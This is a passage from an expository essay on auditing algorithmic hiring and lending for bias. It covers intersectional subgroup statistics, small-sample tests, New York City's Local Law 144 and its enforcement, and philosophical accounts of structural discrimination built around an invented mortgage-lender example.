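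The evidence supports testing all four subgroups, because both audits that found Black men at the bottom would have been misleading if they had reported only single-axis results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average effect of a Black-sounding name was only about −0.07 points, because the loss for men and the gain for women nearly canceled out. The evidence also supports testing the model, prompt and job that an employer intends to use, since a result for one Gemini model did not hold even for the other.

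Much of the data needed to test current models may already exist. Gao and colleagues collected about 24,000 decisions for each combination of race and sex from each of 13 models. Each model's four callback rates alone should be enough to estimate its interaction contrast to within about 1.3 percentage points.

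## Small groups, missing data and New York City's bias-audit law

### How subgroups multiply and shrink

Auditors who invent their applicants can include as many Black women as they need. Auditors who work with records of real applicants cannot, and each attribute they add divides the same people into more and smaller subgroups. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each subgroup of a US census data set that researchers often use to test fairness methods:

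| Attributes combined | Median subgroup | Smallest subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

Smaller data sets can leave very few people in an intersectional subgroup. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a sample of 5,000 hospital patients that contained 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Himmelreich and colleagues estimate that an audit in Europe might have to cover 2,592 subgroups, based on three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities. Even if applicants were spread evenly, the audit would need 64,800 applicants to have 25 in each subgroup.

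A gap in selection rates is weaker evidence of a real difference when the groups are small. In the original applicant pool, the tool selects 55% of white women and 40% of Black women, a gap of 15 percentage points. A z-score expresses the gap as a multiple of the variation that chance would typically produce. With 250 women in each subgroup, that variation is about 4.5 points, so z is about 3.4, and chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand audits. With 25 women in each, the variation is about 14 points, so z is about 1.1, and chance would produce a gap this large in 29% of audits. Black women's impact ratio is 0.727 in both cases.

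The smaller audit is not evidence that the tool treats the two groups alike. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 12 points in Black women's favor to 42 points against them. If the true gap were 15 points, an audit of this size would detect it less than one time in five. An auditor would need about 85 women in each subgroup for an observed gap of 15 points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

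Small samples can also make a fair tool look biased. Suppose a tool gives each person a 50% chance of being selected, and an auditor compares 32 subgroups of 25 people. By chance alone, the highest selection rate would typically be about 70% and the lowest about 30%, giving a worst-case ratio of about 0.4.

### Three requirements for a metric

Most fairness metrics rely on point estimates, which are single best guesses that don't account for chance. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that these become meaningless as subgroups shrink. In a subgroup of one, for example, a model's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. They propose three requirements for a metric that could work for small groups.

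Minimal justice means that no group, especially one that has historically faced discrimination, should have a lower standard of fairness than others. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that Kearns's size-weighted score breaks this rule because it allows larger gaps in smaller groups. The same objection applies with more force to leaving small groups out of an audit, since an omitted group has no standard. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group that is small in the audit may be large in the population.

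Consistent conceptualization requires a metric to apply one idea of fairness throughout. Himmelreich and colleagues think probabilistic fairness fails this requirement because it starts from equality but allows severe inequality as long as few people suffer it.

Incentive compatibility means nobody should be able to improve a score by collecting less data, discarding group labels or making predictions they know to be wrong. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The size-weighted score is the accuracy gap multiplied by the group's share of the data, or 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and the accuracy figures stay the same, the score rises to 0.14. The model now looks 20 times as unfair, even though it is no worse. An auditor could remove this incentive by weighting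 each group by its share of the population instead of its share of the data, but models would still be held to a lower standard for small groups.

Himmelreich and colleagues' own proposal replaces equality with sufficiency, which requires a tool to perform well enough for every group rather than equally well. They calculate a range for each group,

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) ÷ n),

where m is the tool's performance for the group and n is the number of people in it. An "optimist" presumes the tool is fair and uses the top of the range, while a "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and uses the bottom. In both cases the group with the lowest figure determines the result. In the applicant pool, with selection rates as the measure, that group is Black women. Their range is 35% to 45% with 250 people and 24% to 56% with 25.

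The optimist's figure therefore rises from 45% to 56% when there is less evidence, so an employer benefits from not collecting data. The pessimist's figure falls from 35% to 24%, which gives the employer a reason to collect more. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the optimist's version. In their experiments on standard data sets, the optimist's figure generally rose as they added data, but they were also retraining the models, which improved. Adding audit data does not improve a finished tool. Sufficiency also doesn't compare groups. If a selection rate of 35% is enough for Black women, it remains enough when the rate for white men rises to 90%.

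### Pooling information across subgroups

The usual statistical remedy for a small group is to borrow information from related groups, as MAIHDA does. The selection rates for women and for Black applicants, for example, are some guide to the rate for Black women. The hierarchical model by Foulds and colleagues has four steps:

1. The analyst fits a logistic regression that predicts each subgroup's odds of selection from the separate effects of race, sex and any other attributes.
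2. The analyst assumes that the subgroups' true log-odds are scattered around these predictions in a bell curve, and estimates the width of the curve from the data.
3. The model combines each prediction with the subgroup's own record. The estimate for a large subgroup stays close to its record, and the estimate for a small one moves toward the prediction.
4. The analyst repeats the calculation for many plausible values of the unknown quantities, which gives a range for the fairness metric as well as a best estimate.

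When Foulds and colleagues used only a tenth of the census training data, this model predicted new outcomes clearly better than the raw subgroup rates did. With all the data, its advantage was much smaller. No model was best in every test, so they also suggest averaging several models.

A simplified calculation with the applicant pool shows the danger of pooling when subgroups are small. An additive model fitted to all four subgroups predicts a selection rate of 45% for Black women. The calculation assumes that true rates typically differ from such predictions by about five points. With 250 people in each subgroup, the pooled estimate for Black women is 41% and their impact ratio is 0.77, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. With 25 people in each subgroup and the same raw rates, the estimate is 44% and the ratio is 0.81, so the tool passes.

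Pooling assumes that results for a combination of attributes resemble the results for each attribute separately. An interaction violates that assumption, so large interactions in small subgroups are what pooling is most likely to hide.

How well the assumption holds depends on the task. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, trained models on census data from one race-and-sex group at a time and tested them on Black women. For predicting income, the choice of training group made little difference. For predicting long commutes, a model trained on data from Black women scored 67, where guessing scores 50, and models trained on the other groups scored 59 to 64. Combining data on white women and Black men did not seem to close the gap, although the results were noisy. This experiment concerned training, but an auditor who pools data faces the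 same uncertainty.

Herlihy and colleagues instead use the data to set how much to pool. Their regression includes an indicator for every subgroup, an indicator for every single attribute, and other relevant information such as earlier hospital visits. A penalty keeps the weight on each of these small unless it clearly improves the predictions. With no penalty, the estimates are the raw rates, and with a very heavy one, every subgroup gets the same estimate. The analyst chooses a penalty in between by testing which one gives the best predictions on data not used to fit the model.

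To test this, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Their method and two older pooling methods were much more accurate than the raw rates, particularly for subgroups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals from their method were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But the method gains accuracy by accepting some statistical bias, a systematic pull in one direction. This reduces error on average across the 32 subgroups, but can increase it for a subgroup that really is unusual.

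### Tests that adapt to group size

A more accurate estimate still leaves the auditor to decide whether a gap is strong enough evidence of unfairness. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace a fixed threshold, such as ten percentage points, with a test that takes account of the subgroup's size:

1. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected inside the subgroup, and the people selected and rejected outside it.
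2. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test. This estimates the chance variation in the gap from the counts and uses a bell curve to calculate a 95% interval.
3. If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. It starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely, then updates this assumption with the counts. A computer draws many plausible pairs of rates, and the middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the interval.
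4. The auditor reports a violation if the interval does not include zero.

In the applicant pool, the tool selects 40% of Black women and 53.3% of everyone else. With 250 people in each subgroup, the Wald interval for the difference runs from −20 to −6 points, so the auditor reports a violation. With 25 in each, only ten Black women are selected, so the Bayesian test applies. Its interval runs from about −33 to +9 points, so the auditor cannot report a violation.

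The Wald test can be badly wrong for tiny groups. If a tool treats everyone in a group alike, the group's estimated variance is zero and the interval is very narrow. For a subgroup of two people in the census data, the Wald interval was −20.4 to −19.2 points, while the Bayesian interval was −19 to +49. Bootstrapping, a common method that resamples the data, gave the same false precision as the Wald test.

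The Bayesian test's result depends on its starting assumption, called the prior. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on training data, the upper limit for the same two people fell from +49 points to as low as zero. For a subgroup of 210 people, the choice of prior made almost no difference. Ferrara and colleagues also warn that auditors could try several metrics and report only the favorable ones.

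If a subgroup is too small, no result could count as a violation. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), defines the "resolution limit" as the smallest disparity an auditor can detect in a subgroup of a given size. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine people in a subgroup of ten before the test finds a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can find a disadvantage only in a subgroup of at least 35 people, and at that size the tool must reject all of them. Hiring tools often reject most applicants, so many real subgroups are probably too small to test.

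Testing many subgroups can also flag gaps that don't exist. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 2,592 tests of a perfectly fair tool could produce about 130 false alarms. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but that makes real gaps in small subgroups even harder to detect.

A later paper, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), turns the yes-or-no test by Ferrara and colleagues into a score. This score, the "significant excess", is the distance between zero and the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For Black women in the applicant pool, it is about 6 points with 250 people in each subgroup and zero with 25. The paper averages the score over all subgroups, which gives 1.6 points in the larger pool because the other three subgroups score zero. Adding unaffected subgroups would lower the average further, so an auditor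 should also publish each subgroup's score.

The paper uses the same idea to train models. Its method, SAFER, mainly penalizes gaps larger than chance would explain, so that a model does not lose accuracy by correcting random noise. In a German credit data set with about 500 training examples and 32 subgroups, almost no gap met the evidence threshold, and SAFER's prediction error was about 0.53, the same as for a model with no fairness penalty. When the researchers set the threshold to zero, the error rose to 0.69, about the same as for a model that gives everyone a 50% chance.

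On five data sets, SAFER also had the lowest prediction error among methods that at least halved the average significant excess, although its lead on the German data was negligible. This comparison somewhat favors SAFER, because the unfairness measure ignores the same uncertain gaps that SAFER mostly ignores. The paper acknowledges that ignoring these gaps may leave a real disparity in a small subgroup uncorrected. SAFER applies the same standard of evidence to everyone, as minimal justice requires, but this gives the least protection to the groups with the least data.

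### Choosing and collecting categories

Auditors also have to decide how to divide people into subgroups. Wang and colleagues examined the category "Asian Pacific Islander", which combines groups as different as Hmong, Japanese and Asian Indian people. They trained several algorithms with one label for the category, two labels, or more than ten, and always measured gaps between the most detailed groups. The most detailed labels did not always produce the smallest gaps, perhaps because the models learned accidental patterns in small groups.

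Wang and colleagues recommend experimenting with the categories used for training but auditing at the most detailed level available. Auditors can show the uncertainty with error bars and also report figures for the larger group. This advice is sound but hard to follow when groups are small. Wang and colleagues themselves kept only the detailed groups with at least 300 people in this experiment, and Foulds and colleagues merged Native Americans into "other" because there were so few of them.

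An "Other" race category can consist mostly of one group. In the 2000 US census, 97% of people who chose "Other" as their race also identified as Hispanic, so an auditor who dropped that category would have excluded mostly Hispanic people.

Applicants themselves are usually the best source for these categories, but some will not answer, and those who fear discrimination may be the least willing. Auditors can instead infer race or sex from names, addresses or photographs, but mistakes in these guesses tend to hide disparities. If an auditor of the applicant pool guesses race wrongly for a random quarter of the people in each subgroup, the apparent selection rates become 43.75% for Black women and 51.25% for white women, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. Black women's impact ratio rises to 0.81, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

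In practice, errors in inferred race are not random, because a method that relies on names will misclassify Black women whose names are more common among white women. If the screening tool also responds to names, it may treat these women better than other Black women, and the audit will count them as white. Inferred race can still be useful for testing how a tool responds to a name, which is a different question from how it treats people who identify as Black.

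The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation adds another obstacle by prohibiting the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so an auditor can compare women with men more easily than they can compare women from different ethnic groups.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools, to use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Deletion protects applicants' privacy but makes it harder to check later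 whether the correction worked.

The permission adopted in 2024 did not cover employers that merely use a tool, or systems outside the high-risk class. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to both in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires bias audits to report figures for sex combined with race or ethnicity, making it a practical test of subgroup auditing. Employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have it independently audited for bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

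The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate of the same type (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*). Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories give 14 subgroups under the rules the city adopted in 2023. For the original applicant pool, the employer would have to publish ratios of 0.905 for women, 0.905 for Black applicants and 0.727 for Black women. The rules treat all Asian applicants as one category, so the published ratios don't show differences between, for example, Hmong and Japanese applicants.

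When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. This can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top 5%, because two groups can be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of scoring in the top 5%.

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This threshold is a poor guide to statistical reliability because it ignores the number of people in the category. The auditor could exclude a subgroup of 1,900 from a pool of 100,000 applicants, even though the margin of error for its selection rate is only about two percentage points, but must include a subgroup of three in a pool of 100. The published summary must still give an excluded group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

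The rules also allow an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling data makes the subgroups larger, but it can hide gaps between groups at individual employers, as researchers found with data from the hiring-software company pymetrics.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must reach. AI Audits USA writes that auditors flag any ratio below 0.80, but that threshold comes from the federal four-fifths rule. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.727 for Black women has complied with the city law and can keep using the tool. The employer may still face a federal discrimination claim, and the published ratio would help the plaintiffs.

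Employers therefore have a reason not to publish. According to the same website, the penalty is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 a day for continuing ones, which may seem a small risk compared with a lawsuit. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit. An outsider usually cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, does not use an automated hiring tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. A trade-press report on the research, PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*,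 adds that nobody checks whether the results that employers publish are accurate.

In December 2025, an audit by the State Comptroller called the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's team found 17 at the same companies (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). The Comptroller's summary, reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular difficulty enforcing the law when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

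The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and DCI Consulting reports that the department agreed to adopt most of them. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the enforcement gaps among the main developments for employers that use AI. They also listed an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to give notice when they use it. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect existing employees.

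## What structural discrimination means

Structural discrimination is disadvantage that institutions, rules and past injustice together impose on a group. It can occur without a biased decision-maker, and each institution may follow rules that look reasonable on their own. With enough data, an auditor can establish that a gap in selection rates between groups is real, but whether the gap is structural discrimination depends on what caused it.

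### An accurate lender

Suppose a lender uses a model to decide on mortgage applications from two groups of 1,000 people each. For decades, banks, landlords and public agencies kept the second group's parents and grandparents out of the neighborhoods where house prices later rose. The exclusion has ended, but the second group still has much less wealth, and a household without savings is more likely to miss payments when someone loses a job. The model does not use group membership. It estimates each applicant's chance of repaying as either 0.9 or 0.1, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9.

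| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 540 | 270 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 30 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 40 | 70 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 360 | 630 |

Real default rates are far lower, but these figures keep the arithmetic simple. They give the following results:

| Metric | First group | Second group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | Equal |
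| Calibration: repayment at a score of 0.9 | 90% | 90% | Satisfied |
| Calibration: repayment at a score of 0.1 | 10% | 10% | Satisfied |
| Demographic parity: approval rate | 60% | 30% | Fails, with an impact ratio of 0.50 |
| Equalized odds: approval of people who would repay | 93% | 79% | Fails |
| Equalized odds: approval of people who would default | 14% | 5% | Fails |

The metrics conflict because the base rates differ: 58% of the first group would repay and 34% of the second.

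Every figure could be the same if the groups were people over 40 and people under 25, so none of the metrics can distinguish the two cases. Young adults have less wealth mainly because they have had less time to save, and most will eventually join the better-off group. Few people would call that structural discrimination, so inequality between groups is not enough for it.

### Direct, indirect and institutional discrimination

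Small changes to the lender's conduct would turn the case into a more familiar kind of discrimination. The lender would be discriminating directly if it deducted points from applicants for belonging to the second group. It would be discriminating indirectly if it refused small mortgages for no good business reason and the second group mostly bought cheaper homes. The lender's actual reliance on wealth also puts the second group at a disadvantage, but the lender can defend it by pointing out that wealth predicts repayment.

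Institutional discrimination is harder to separate from structural discrimination, and many writers use the terms interchangeably. Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton introduced the term "institutional racism" in their 1967 book *Black Power* and applied it to the ordinary operation of respected institutions across a whole society. A useful distinction is that institutional discrimination can arise within one organization, for example if the lender advertised only in the first group's neighborhoods, while structural discrimination involves several institutions. Here, the housing market, public agencies and the credit market together produce a result that none produces alone.

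### Young's account of structural injustice

Most writers on AI fairness use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) begins with Sandy, a white single mother who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer has bought her apartment building, so she and her two children must move. She can't afford the few apartments near her job, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car to live farther away. She finds a small apartment, but the landlord wants a deposit of three months' rent. She no longer has the money, and faces homelessness.

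Nobody in the story mistreats Sandy, and one rental agent goes out of his way to help. Young argues that she still suffers an injustice. Sandy has done nothing wrong, and her trouble comes from a shortage of decent cheap housing, which is a predictable result of how markets, planning and finance normally work rather than bad luck. The ordinary decisions of many people and institutions, including mortgage lenders, together produce the shortage.

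Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, defines structural injustice as existing when institutions together put "large categories of persons under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation", while giving other people power over them or an abundance of resources. For Young, the injustice lies in how social structures constrain some people and benefit others, not in constraint itself, since all structures constrain people.

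Young's definition covers more than structural discrimination in two ways. The disadvantaged people need not share a protected attribute, and their disadvantage need not stem from a past wrong. Her argument about Sandy, for example, does not depend on Sandy's race or sex. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) defines structural injustice more narrowly, as circumstances that reinforce and compound earlier injustice. The lender case fits both definitions, but Sandy's fits only Young's unless someone can identify an earlier injustice behind the housing shortage.

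Young also contrasts two ways of judging a harm. Courts usually look for a departure from a normal state of affairs, such as a theft or an oil spill, and try to restore what was there before. Calling an injustice structural means judging the normal state of affairs itself to be partly unacceptable. Calibration belongs to the first approach, because it checks the lender's predictions against repayment under the existing distribution of wealth.

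### Freeman's two perspectives

In *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978), the legal scholar Alan Freeman drew a related contrast in American race discrimination law, between the perpetrator's perspective and the victim's. The perpetrator's perspective treats discrimination as a series of actions that particular people inflict on their victims, so the remedy is to stop those actions. From the victim's perspective, discrimination consists of "conditions of actual social existence as a member of a perpetual underclass". These include a lack of jobs, money and housing, and the experience of always being seen as a member of a group. On this view, the problem continues until the conditions change.

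Freeman argues that the law adopted the perpetrator's perspective through two requirements. The first is fault, which separates a few blameworthy people from everyone else. The others can then think of themselves as innocent, and they resent bearing any of the burden of a remedy. The second is causation, which requires victims to link their situation to a particular wrongdoer's conduct. Any disadvantage they cannot link to such conduct appears to be an accident or a lack of merit. Freeman thought that the courts went beyond this perspective for a time in their remedies, then returned to it.

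An auditor who takes the perpetrator's perspective examines the lender's rules and staff, finds no bias and ends the audit. An applicant from the second group could object only by naming the people who excluded their grandparents and showing how that exclusion led to the refusal. From the victim's perspective, the important fact is that 70% of the group cannot get a mortgage. But Freeman's contrast between the two perspectives does not determine what the lender, as one institution among many, should do about it.

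### The argument for an audit finding

The argument that an audit should report the lender's approval gap as discrimination has five premises:

1. The exclusion from housing was wrongful discrimination.
2. The exclusion is a main cause of the second group's lower wealth, and therefore of its lower approval rate.
3. By refusing mortgages to people with little wealth, the lender helps to pass the disadvantage on, because people who cannot buy homes have less to leave to their children.
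4. A practice that helps to pass on a wrongful group disadvantage is part of structural discrimination, even if it is accurate and nobody involved is biased.
5. An audit for discrimination should find any discrimination in which the system plays a part.

The first premise is true by design in the invented case. It has a real counterpart in the United States, where, as Tang and colleagues describe, districts on official "redlining" maps were drawn according to residents' race, and redlining channeled Black households into particular neighborhoods. The second and third premises are factual claims that an auditor of a real lender would have to support with evidence. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the fourth and fifth.

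### Whether discrimination needs an agent

Many philosophers define discrimination in a way that rules out the fourth premise. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that an agent discriminates against a group when it treats some people worse than others because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially salient group. The lender refuses people because of their savings, and it would refuse a member of the first group with the same savings. Benjamin Eidelson also ties discrimination to differential treatment, and doubts that even indirect discrimination counts as discrimination. He argues that discrimination is wrong when it shows disrespect for people, and a housing market cannot respect or disrespect anyone. Andrew Altman, in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, starts from acts, practices or policies that disadvantage people because of their group.

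These definitions reflect a concern about weakening the word "discrimination". Calling a lender discriminatory is an accusation of wrongdoing. If the word also covers accurate decisions made in good faith, it loses some of its force against a lender that marks people down for their race. Young shared this concern. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she wanted to reserve "discrimination" for intentional and explicit policies of exclusion or preference, and to call the wider problem oppression.

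Defenders of the fourth premise can reply that the law has used the word "discrimination" more broadly since *Griggs*, which forbade some neutral practices even without proof of intent. Altman also accepts a structural form of discrimination, which exists when the rules of a society's major institutions reliably and unjustly disadvantage certain groups. This definition refers to rules instead of a discriminating agent, but it still requires a judgment that the disadvantage is unjust.

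Another reply is to accept the finding but not call it discrimination. The philosopher Wilfried Hinsch separates non-discrimination, which concerns the selection procedure, from two requirements of distributive justice: the burdens on individuals must be proportionate, and the procedure must be compatible with a just overall distribution of benefits and burdens. A lender could avoid discrimination and still fail both requirements. Tang and colleagues likewise treat discrimination and structural injustice as two forms of unfairness, and note that structural injustice can persist after the prejudice that led to unjust treatment has largely gone.

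This second reply is stronger because it does not depend on a disputed definition, but it changes the fifth premise. An auditor checking compliance with discrimination law may have no reason to look for other injustices, so someone must decide in advance that the audit should cover them.

### Whether the injustice lies in housing

A critic can accept that the second group suffers an injustice and still deny that the model is at fault. The model did not create the wealth gap, and it predicts repayment equally well for both groups. A perfect model would approve 58% of the first group and 34% of the second, so 24 points of the 30-point gap in approval rates would remain. To raise the second group's approval rate to 60%, the lender would have to approve 300 more people who scored 0.1. About 270 of them would default, and some could end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Blaming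 the model could also distract from housing policy, which could do more about the cause.

*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022), which uses health care as its main example, replies that bias in AI is itself a structural injustice, which arises when a system and the social conditions around it together deepen existing inequalities. On this account, the injustice lies in the combination of housing history and lending, not in either one alone. The account requires a baseline, because if the lender's staff had approved only 20% of the second group before the lender adopted the model, the model might be reducing the inequality.

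The lender also has more control over the outcome than the objection implies. It refused 70 people in the second group who would have repaid, and records of regular rent payments might identify some of them. Repayment also depends partly on the terms of the loan, so the model's predictions are accurate only for the loans the lender currently offers. If the lender let borrowers pause payments after losing a job, some of the predicted defaulters would repay.

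These replies show that an auditor can separate the part of the gap that the lender could change from the part that would require action elsewhere. They do not make the lender responsible for the whole gap.

### Whether the concept is too wide to use

Structural discrimination may also be too broad a concept to guide an audit. In a society with a long history of exclusion, almost any tool that uses income, schooling, address or health will reflect some of that exclusion in its decisions. If auditors report structural discrimination in every tool, their reports won't help a buyer choose between two of them. Auditors have no threshold comparable to the four-fifths rule, and much of the evidence lies outside the lender's files. Responsibility may become so widely shared that nobody acts.

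Young answers the last point with her social connection model of responsibility. Under the usual liability model, responsibility means identifying who caused a completed wrong and punishing them or making them pay. Young would keep this model for cases such as breaking labor laws or beating workers. But when thousands of people contribute to an ongoing harm, nobody can trace each person's share. The social connection model is therefore mainly forward-looking. Everyone who takes part in the process shares a responsibility to help change it, whether or not they are to blame. An auditor could report the lender's part in the gap as a reason to act, without accusing the lender of wrongdoing.

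Young's 2003 lecture names connection, power, privilege and interest as considerations in deciding who should do what, and her later work adds the ability to act collectively. The lender has power over its criteria and loan terms, and it may profit from the existing property market. Refused applicants have the strongest interest in change. Lenders that already belong to a trade association could agree on a common way to count rent payments.

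One criticism of Young's model is that it lets culpable people off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that it plays down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for voting to continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. In the housing case, a bank that had itself refused the applicants' grandparents would bear blame for those refusals as well as sharing a duty to improve matters. Young's model allows for this because it supplements liability rather than replacing it, but an auditor who used only the forward-looking part could miss the bank's blame.

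Young's model does not supply a threshold either. The objection therefore succeeds against using structural discrimination as a pass-or-fail test. It is weaker against narrower comparisons, such as which of two models refuses loans to fewer people who have little wealth but would repay.

### Criticisms of fairness research

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that research on fair algorithms has inherited three weaknesses from discrimination law. The first is the search for a culprit. Researchers often accept that nobody intended to discriminate, but then look for bad data or a bad algorithm in place of Freeman's bad actor. They set aside any disadvantage they cannot trace to a particular fault. This approach would miss the disadvantage in the lender case, where there is no faulty component to repair.

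The second weakness is a focus on one attribute at a time and on disadvantage alone. Hoffmann wants researchers to also examine how institutions produce advantage. In the lender case, they would ask how the first group came to own homes that rose in value, as well as why the second group did not. The third weakness is a narrow concern with rights, opportunities and resources, which leaves out harms to dignity and the question of who has the power to set the standards by which institutions judge people. Even equal error rates can have unequal effects, since a richer applicant has more time and money to contest a mistake.

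Educational testing shows that a field can refine its metrics for decades while giving less thought to the standards behind them. *Beyond "Fairness"* (Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues, 2021) describes six decades of statistical work on whether exams such as the SAT measure different groups equally well. Test developers paid much less attention to how they defined ability, or to whom a test might harm even if it worked as intended.

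Hoffmann does not regard the three weaknesses as fatal, and proposes directions for research rather than a test auditors could run. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues more specifically, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), that the field cannot currently accommodate structural injustice, because a single number leaves out power and social relations. Fairness metrics generally rest on ideals of distributive justice, which concern who should receive which benefits and burdens. Mirsch and colleagues explain that Young thought a theory of justice should begin with domination and oppression. On this view, unfair distributions are symptoms of those deeper problems.

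The comparison with young and old borrowers supports Kasirzadeh's claim, because the metrics can be the same whether the history behind them is just or unjust. But the metrics can still help detect symptoms. An impact ratio of 0.50 would give an auditor a reason to investigate, whereas the calibration results alone would not. Kasirzadeh also does not reject measurement altogether and is among the researchers, along with Tang, who argue that fairness research should quantify structural injustice through features of places and institutions.

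### Metrics as measures of deviation

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, defend a more modest role for group-fairness metrics. Theories of distributive justice usually describe what each individual should receive, while these metrics compare groups. In their account, the auditor first chooses an ideal distribution among individuals. No real system achieves it perfectly, so the auditor then checks whether the deviations fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Hertweck and colleagues call an unfair pattern of deviations a structural injustice.

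The result depends on the ideal against which the lender is compared. Suppose the ideal is that everyone who would repay gets a mortgage and nobody else does. The lender makes 100 errors in each group, but 40 are wrongful refusals in the first group and 70 in the second. Now suppose the ideal is that everyone benefits equally, with a mortgage counting as 1 and a refusal as 0. The overall average benefit is 0.45, and the first group's average is 0.15 above that while the second group's is 0.15 below.

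Hertweck and colleagues think the right ideal depends on the context, and they warn that equality can have perverse results. For example, the lender could equalize approval rates by refusing 300 more people in the first group, which would help nobody in the second.

Their proposal makes an auditor's moral assumptions explicit, which improves on choosing a metric by habit. It conflicts with Kasirzadeh's position less than it seems to, because Hertweck and colleagues say they strongly agree with Kasirzadeh's criticism and use "structural injustice" only for what an auditor can evaluate from a system's own data. In that sense, the lender's results would be equally unjust if the two groups were people over 40 and people under 25. To distinguish the two cases by Young's definition, the auditor would need evidence from outside the lender's data about what caused the wealth gap and what maintains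 it.

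## Measuring structural effects with data

Researchers can rarely tell from the records of a single AI system whether a gap between groups is structural. They have looked for further evidence in the conditions people live in before a decision, what happens to them afterwards, and the combined decisions of many employers.

### Social determinants

Tang and colleagues argue that fairness research should measure social determinants as well as protected attributes. A social determinant is a feature of a place or institution that affects the people in it. Under their definition it must meet three conditions:

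1. It describes a context that several people share, such as a neighborhood or a school district, and not a single person.
2. It differs between contexts largely because of social forces, such as public spending or policy.
3. If it is an average or a percentage, the boundaries of the context do not depend on the characteristics of the people inside it.

School funding per pupil in a zip code meets all three conditions. An applicant's race fails the first. The zip code itself fails the second because it is only a label. A government can improve the schools or the air in a zip code, but not the zip code itself. The racial make-up of a zip code counts as a social determinant, but the racial make-up of a district on an old redlining map does not, because officials drew those districts by race. This exclusion is awkward because redlining helped cause the inequalities the proposal is meant to measure.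 An auditor could still measure redlining's effects through school funding or pollution in the same areas.

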